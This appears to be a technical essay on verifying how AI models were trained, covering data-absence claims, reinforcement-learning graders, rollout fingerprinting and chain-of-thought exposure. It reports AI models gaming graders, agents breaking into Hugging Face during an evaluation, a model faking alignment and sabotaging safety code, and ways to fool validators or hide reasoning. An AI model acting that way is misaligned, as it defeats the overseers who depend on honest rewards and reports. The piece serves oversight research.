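Even honest retraining may leave a trace of deleted data. *Forget Unlearning* shows that records become interdependent when people delete their data in response to published models. Suppose Bob deletes his record because of something a model revealed about Alice. If Alice later deletes hers, Bob's absence from the dataset still depends on what her record contained.

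### Absence claims that are within reach

Absence is easiest to prove when the corpus was written after training ended. If a benchmark author writes new questions after the developer has published a hash of the final weights, the model can't have trained on the questions or on anything derived from them. This proof requires neither a filter nor a list of inputs, but the author has to avoid reworking old questions, and the verifier has to check that the tested model matches the hash.

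For text that already exists, a developer could support a narrower claim, such as this one:

> Training began from random weights with a committed seed. The trainer read only documents that had passed filter F. F compared every document in every committed shard with C and removed any that shared more than five runs of 13 words with it. In an independent test, F caught 97 percent of altered copies of C.

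Researchers have built working versions of the main parts, including signed filter runs and loaders that hash what they read. Nobody has yet shown these parts working together on a large cluster, and the claim that a corpus was never used still depends on genuine hardware and a careful review of the code. Together, the parts would give many copyright holders and benchmark authors much better evidence than a developer's word. A biosecurity regulator would need a topic classifier instead of word matching, and would have to decide how many missed documents to accept.

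Proving "no derivative" is realistic only for unusual training sets, such as one made entirely of books printed before C was written. Proving "no influence" is even harder for a well-known work. Differential privacy can limit the influence of each record, but the limit weakens as the number of related records grows, and a famous novel may have left traces in millions of web pages.

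## Reinforcement learning: attesting rewards, graders and environments

In reinforcement learning, a developer can't commit to the training text in advance, because the model writes most of it during the run. A reviewer also learns much less from the loss code than in pretraining, because the trainer receives a number from a grader and makes the text that earned a high number more likely, whatever that text is.

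### One trainer, opposite objectives

The usual objective, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for tasks with checkable answers, is the expected reward minus a penalty:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a task, y is the model's complete attempt at it (a rollout), and r is the reward. The policy π_θ is the set of probabilities that the model with weights θ gives to the possible rollouts. The KL term measures how far these probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of the stage, and β sets the size of the penalty.

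Many developers improve J with a method called GRPO. As *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out, the trainer samples G rollouts for the same task and gives each one an advantage, which compares its reward with the group's average r̄ and standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Leaving out the KL penalty and a rule that limits the size of each change, the update is

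θ ← θ + η · (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ( yᵢ | x )

Suppose the model attempts a dangerous question four times, refusing twice and answering twice. If the grader gives 1 to a refusal and 0 to an answer, the refusals have an advantage of +1 and the answers −1. If the grader swaps these rewards, the advantages change sign and the update moves the weights in exactly the opposite direction. The trainer's code, its launch hash, the task and the four rollouts are the same in both cases.

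The penalty matters as well. The policy that maximises J gives each rollout a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). If the reference model answers the dangerous question 1 percent of the time, training to the optimum has these results:

| Reward for answering | Reward for refusing | β | Probability of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.7% |
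| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Under 0.0001% |

A record of the objective therefore has to identify the grader, the tasks, the reference model and β, as well as the trainer.

### How firmly a verifier can identify each grader

| Grader | What the developer can hash beforehand | What the trainer can only log | What a verifier can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program or unit test | Code, test cases, libraries, time limits | Results that depend on timing | Nearly every score |
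| Frozen reward model | Weights, tokenizer, input template | Scores | Every score, apart from rounding |
| Language-model judge inside the TEE | Weights, instructions, sampling settings | Random choices and verdicts | Every verdict, given the same seed and arithmetic |
| Judge reached through an outside service | Instructions and request format | Requests and replies | A new request, perhaps to a different model |
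| Human raters | Instructions and rating screen | Ratings, and who gave them | A new rating by someone else |
| Live web | Code of the browsing tool | Every page and reply | The update from the logged pages, but not the visit |

Programs are the easiest graders to identify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists symbolic mathematics checkers, formal proof checkers, unit tests, database lookups and game results. A verifier can rerun any of these on a logged answer. Time limits are a minor problem because a correct program may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

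The guide argues that such a grader leaves no flawed reward model to exploit, and that the only possible failure is an output that passes the check without being correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested the effect of this failure by training a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened graders while an exact grader scored every rollout. In every repeated run, training on one lenient grader produced a lower true reward than training on the exact grader, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. The model exploited a second lenient grader even more.

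An auditor could use the same arrangement. If the developer keeps the full text of the rollouts, the auditor can score a sample with a stricter grader and check whether the two sets of scores diverge during training. A log of rewards alone wouldn't be enough. The auditor also needs a better grader than the developer's, and for many tasks nobody has an exact grader.

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It usually gives each answer a score R, and its developer trains it so that

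Pr( a preferred to b ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( R(b) − R(a) ) )

A frozen reward model's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so one hash identifies it for the whole run. Reviewers cannot tell what the model rewards by reading its weights, but they can test it on chosen pairs of answers. The reward model was itself trained, so the verifier also needs the records of that training run and the comparisons it used. If the developer retrains the reward model partway through the policy's training, each version needs a separate entry in the log.

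When a language model is the judge, its instructions are part of the objective. Adding "do not mark down flattery" to the judge's prompt changes what the policy learns, even though the judge's weights stay the same. The judge also reads the policy's text, which may sway the verdict, for example by claiming that the answer has already passed a review. All the hashes would still be correct in that case, so someone would have to read the rollouts to notice the problem.

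A judge model run by an outside service is harder to identify, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. The developer can log every request and reply, but a verifier who sends the same request a year later may reach a different model or none. The service would have to attest the model's weights, with a signed record like Laminator's that binds each answer to a question and a model.

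Human judgments do not exist until someone makes them. A verifier can check them later by showing the same answers to new raters, but honest raters disagree. If two raters normally agree on 70 percent of comparisons, new ratings will differ from genuine old ones about 30 percent of the time, so the check can expose wholesale fabrication but not modest tampering. Spoken guidance to raters may leave no record. Developers commonly use the ratings to train a reward model, in which case the ratings become a dataset that the developer can commit to before the policy starts training.

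Environments range from fully repeatable simulations to the open web. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) demonstrates a way to check logs from repeatable simulations, though its study used only two environments. For every logged action, the verifier restarts the simulation from the recorded seed, repeats the action, and compares the resulting state and reward with the log. A hash chain covers each environment step and weight update, so later edits would be detectable. According to the paper, these checks don't establish that the stated training procedure produced the log, or that the logging software recorded the run faithfully. A measured trainer on genuine hardware could supply evidence on both points.

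Live web pages change, and a search engine may rank results differently an hour later. A verifier can use logged pages to repeat the weight update but can't confirm that the sites returned them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says frontier models should for now train without live internet access. OpenAI made this change to contain its models, but it would also help a verifier, because a developer can hash a closed environment and a stored collection of web pages before training starts.

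### Checking rollouts from untrusted machines

Generating rollouts can take more computing power than updating the weights, which gives developers a reason to outsource it. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Trusted central machines updated the weights, while machines that almost anyone could contribute generated the rollouts. A contributor might save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short.

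To catch this, Prime Intellect used TOPLOC, which makes short fingerprints of a model's hidden states, the internal values it computes for each token. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a TOPLOC fingerprint tolerates small differences, so two GPUs that round differently can still match. A rollout goes through these steps:

1. The worker downloads the current weights and checks their SHA-256 hash against the trainer's.
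2. A seed determines which questions the worker gets, so it can't pick easy ones. The seed combines the worker's address, the training step and the number of rollouts it has already submitted for that step.
3. As the model writes, the worker makes a fingerprint for every 32 tokens.
4. A trusted validator runs the finished text through the same model and compares the fingerprints.

Validation can be up to 100 times as fast as generation, because a model can process a finished text all at once but has to write it one token at a time. Making the fingerprints slowed the workers by about 1 percent. According to *TOPLOC* (2025), each fingerprint is 258 bytes, and the fingerprints for a rollout of 10,000 tokens total about 81 kilobytes. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

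A worker could still have a small model write the text and then run the large model over it once to make valid fingerprints. Validators therefore check the probability the large model assigns to each token, because text written by a smaller model has an extra cluster of tokens with probabilities near zero. Validators also reject an answer that stops before the maximum length unless the model gave the end-of-text token a probability above 0.1.

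*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check, called grail Proof, meant to stop workers from submitting rollouts made with an outdated or modified checkpoint. For each token, it compresses the 32 largest hidden-state values to 4 bytes, about half of TOPLOC's storage.

All this is evidence about which model processed the text, but it is much weaker evidence about the reward. In INTELLECT-2, the workers ran the unit tests for programming tasks on their own machines. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one validator check that covers rewards, and it tests only whether the reported values lie within set bounds. A worker could therefore report full marks for a program that failed without being caught, unless somebody reran the tests. Rerunning them would take little compute for short programs.

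INTELLECT-2's design assumes that the trainer is honest, but a regulator may not be able to assume this and would then have to check the trainer too. It could run the validator itself if it had access to the weights, but the fingerprints wouldn't show whether the developer had selected which rollouts to train on. The seed in INTELLECT-2 fixes the questions but not the random numbers that decide which tokens the model writes. A developer could therefore generate ten groups of answers to each question and keep the group in which flattering answers happened to score best. Every rollout would be genuine, and the grader would be the declared one, but the selection would change what the model learned. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to the token seeds too, and log the rollouts it discards.

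### One rollout from task to update

Suppose that a task asks the model to write a function that removes duplicates from a list. The model reasons for a while, runs a draft in a sandbox (an isolated computer), and submits a final version, which a program then tests. To connect this rollout to the new weights, a verifier needs evidence at every step:

| Step | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
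|---|---|---|
| The sampler picks the task | Root hash of the task set, sampler's seed | The developer may have chosen tasks that favour some behaviour |
| The model writes its reasoning and code | Checkpoint hash, token seed, text, fingerprints | The log may omit discarded rollouts |
| The sandbox runs the draft | Hash of the sandbox image, log of each command and reply | The sandbox may have an unnoticed connection to the outside |
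| A parser builds the grader's input | Hash of the parser's code, exact input | The input may include text that the grader shouldn't see |
| The grader returns a reward | Hash of the program and test cases, reward | The tests may accept a wrong answer |
| The trainer computes the advantage | Rewards of all G rollouts in the group | The trainer may have dropped some of the group |
| The trainer updates the weights | Signed record of the old weights, batch, settings and new weights | Other updates may be missing, if someone has broken the hardware |

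The amount of storage is manageable. A rollout of 10,000 tokens needs about 40 kilobytes for the text and 81 kilobytes for TOPLOC's fingerprints. A run with 100 million such rollouts would produce about 12 terabytes, roughly the size of 32 full checkpoints of a model with 32 billion parameters. Logs of tool use could add a lot to this.

The rule that limits each change compares a token's probability under the current weights with its probability under older weights, and a verifier who wants to repeat the update also has to know which older weights the trainer used. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* gives a version that uses the weights that generated the rollout. INTELLECT-2's trainer instead used the weights at the start of the optimisation step, because the rollout might have come from an earlier checkpoint. A verifier who assumed the wrong version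 would compute a different update and might accuse an honest developer.

Replay with signed records is the practical option for now, since existing zero-knowledge proofs of training don't cover reinforcement learning.

### Testing a claim about graders and private reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. If a grader penalized suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide that reasoning and still cheat.

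OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, includes guidelines for reinforcement learning (a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable). The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* paraphrases one of them as saying that automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning. A guideline doesn't establish that a given run followed it, but this one is a good test case for attestation because it mostly concerns which text one piece of software passes to another.

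Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that some graders received the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the rollouts. OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error at Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed.

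To support the claim for one run, the launch hash or a signed record has to cover the parser that separates reasoning from answer, the template that builds each grader's input, and the code that sends that input. A reviewer should look closely at how the parser handles odd cases. If an output has no marker for the end of the reasoning, the parser might treat the whole output as the answer.

The trainer then has to log, for every rollout, the chain of thought, the final answer, and the exact input to every grader. Measured code can compare these during training and raise an alarm if a grader's input contains a run of 13 words that appears in the chain of thought but not in the final answer. This would catch copied text but not a summary of the reasoning.

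A verifier who doubts the code can sample the log. If 1.5 percent of rollouts went to a faulty grader, 200 inputs chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. For an error that affects 8 percent of rollouts, 36 inputs give the same chance. If 30,000 random inputs contain no reasoning, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that at most one rollout in 10,000 was affected. An error in a template affects every rollout that uses it, so taking a few inputs from each grader at several points in the run would work better than sampling at random. Redwood Research notes that an earlier error at Anthropic affected only a small number of episodes, mostly near the end of training.

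Several routes from the reasoning to the reward bypass the graders' inputs:

- A program that rewards short rollouts may count the reasoning tokens. Whether it "sees" the reasoning depends on how the developer defines the word.
- A monitor may read the reasoning and remove rollouts that mention cheating. No grader has then seen the reasoning, but the model still has less reason to mention cheating.
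- The model may copy its reasoning into code comments or a notes file, which the grader may legitimately read.

To cover these cases, the verifier has to trace everything that affects the reward or the decision to keep a rollout. A more precise claim would be that, apart from listed exceptions, no calculation that affects either one takes the chain of thought as an input.

If the verifier finds a violation, the logs can also help measure its effect. An auditor could run the same grader on each affected rollout with and without the reasoning, then divide the average difference in reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. Redwood Research asked OpenAI for almost exactly this figure. OpenAI had reported that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research considered this moderately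 strong evidence that the error did little harm, but thought that a small effect could still matter over a very large run.

In its hypothetical example, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, and the grader penalises only those. That would be 15 rollouts in every million. A verifier would need to sample about 200,000 rollouts at random from the whole run to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one of these. By the end of the run, the model might have stopped mentioning the wish.

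Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader doesn't stop training from changing that reasoning. The update applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so a reward for the final answer also makes the reasoning that led to it more likely. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Perfect evidence that the grader never saw the reasoning would therefore rule out only one of the known causes of misleading reasoning.

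### The objective the developer specifies and the one the model learns

With a complete set of records, a verifier could state which behaviour earned a reward on which tasks, but the model may still have learned to pursue something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

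A verifier could have hashed that game, repeated every episode and confirmed every reward, and all the evidence would have supported the claim that the developer trained the agent to collect coins. But two policies that behave alike on every training task earn the same rewards, so the verifier can't tell from the rewards which one the agent has learned. To find out, the verifier has to test the finished agent with the coin somewhere else.

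Flawed graders widen the gap. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect ways to cheat as the company scaled up reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) examined what else a model learns when it cheats. Researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments they knew to be vulnerable. One trick was to end the program early in a way that the test software counted as success.

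The model learned to cheat on the tasks and also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't behave badly elsewhere. The prompt's wording thus greatly changed the resulting model, even though cheating earned a reward in both cases. A record of the objective should therefore include the exact prompts. But even with the prompts, a verifier could not have deduced the result from the code, and would have had to run the experiment or test the model.

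Access to training data can help people discover what a model has learned. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. They first trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded.

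Four teams who knew nothing of this investigated the model. Three had the weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. Their methods included searching the data, analysing the model's internal features and probing its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model questions and didn't find the goal. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show how much the data alone contributed.

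The result is still encouraging for attestation. The invented documents were an important clue, and a dishonest developer would have removed them before handing over the data. With a dataset commitment tied to the training run, the teams could have detected the removal, though they would still have had to work out what the documents had done to the model.

Outside assessors have begun to attempt something similar with commercial models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support, the first of which is that training did not incentivise the model to subvert its developer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other assessors. The AI commentator Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months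 and publish a report on training incentives. They will have access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and researchers. Zvi welcomes the project but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Apollo's staff can ask why a grader rewards a certain behaviour and test whether the model has learned it, and signed records can't replace that work. But the staff depend on OpenAI to give them the right files. Signed records of the run would let them check that the graders, prompts and data they receive were used to train the model, and that the list of interventions is complete.
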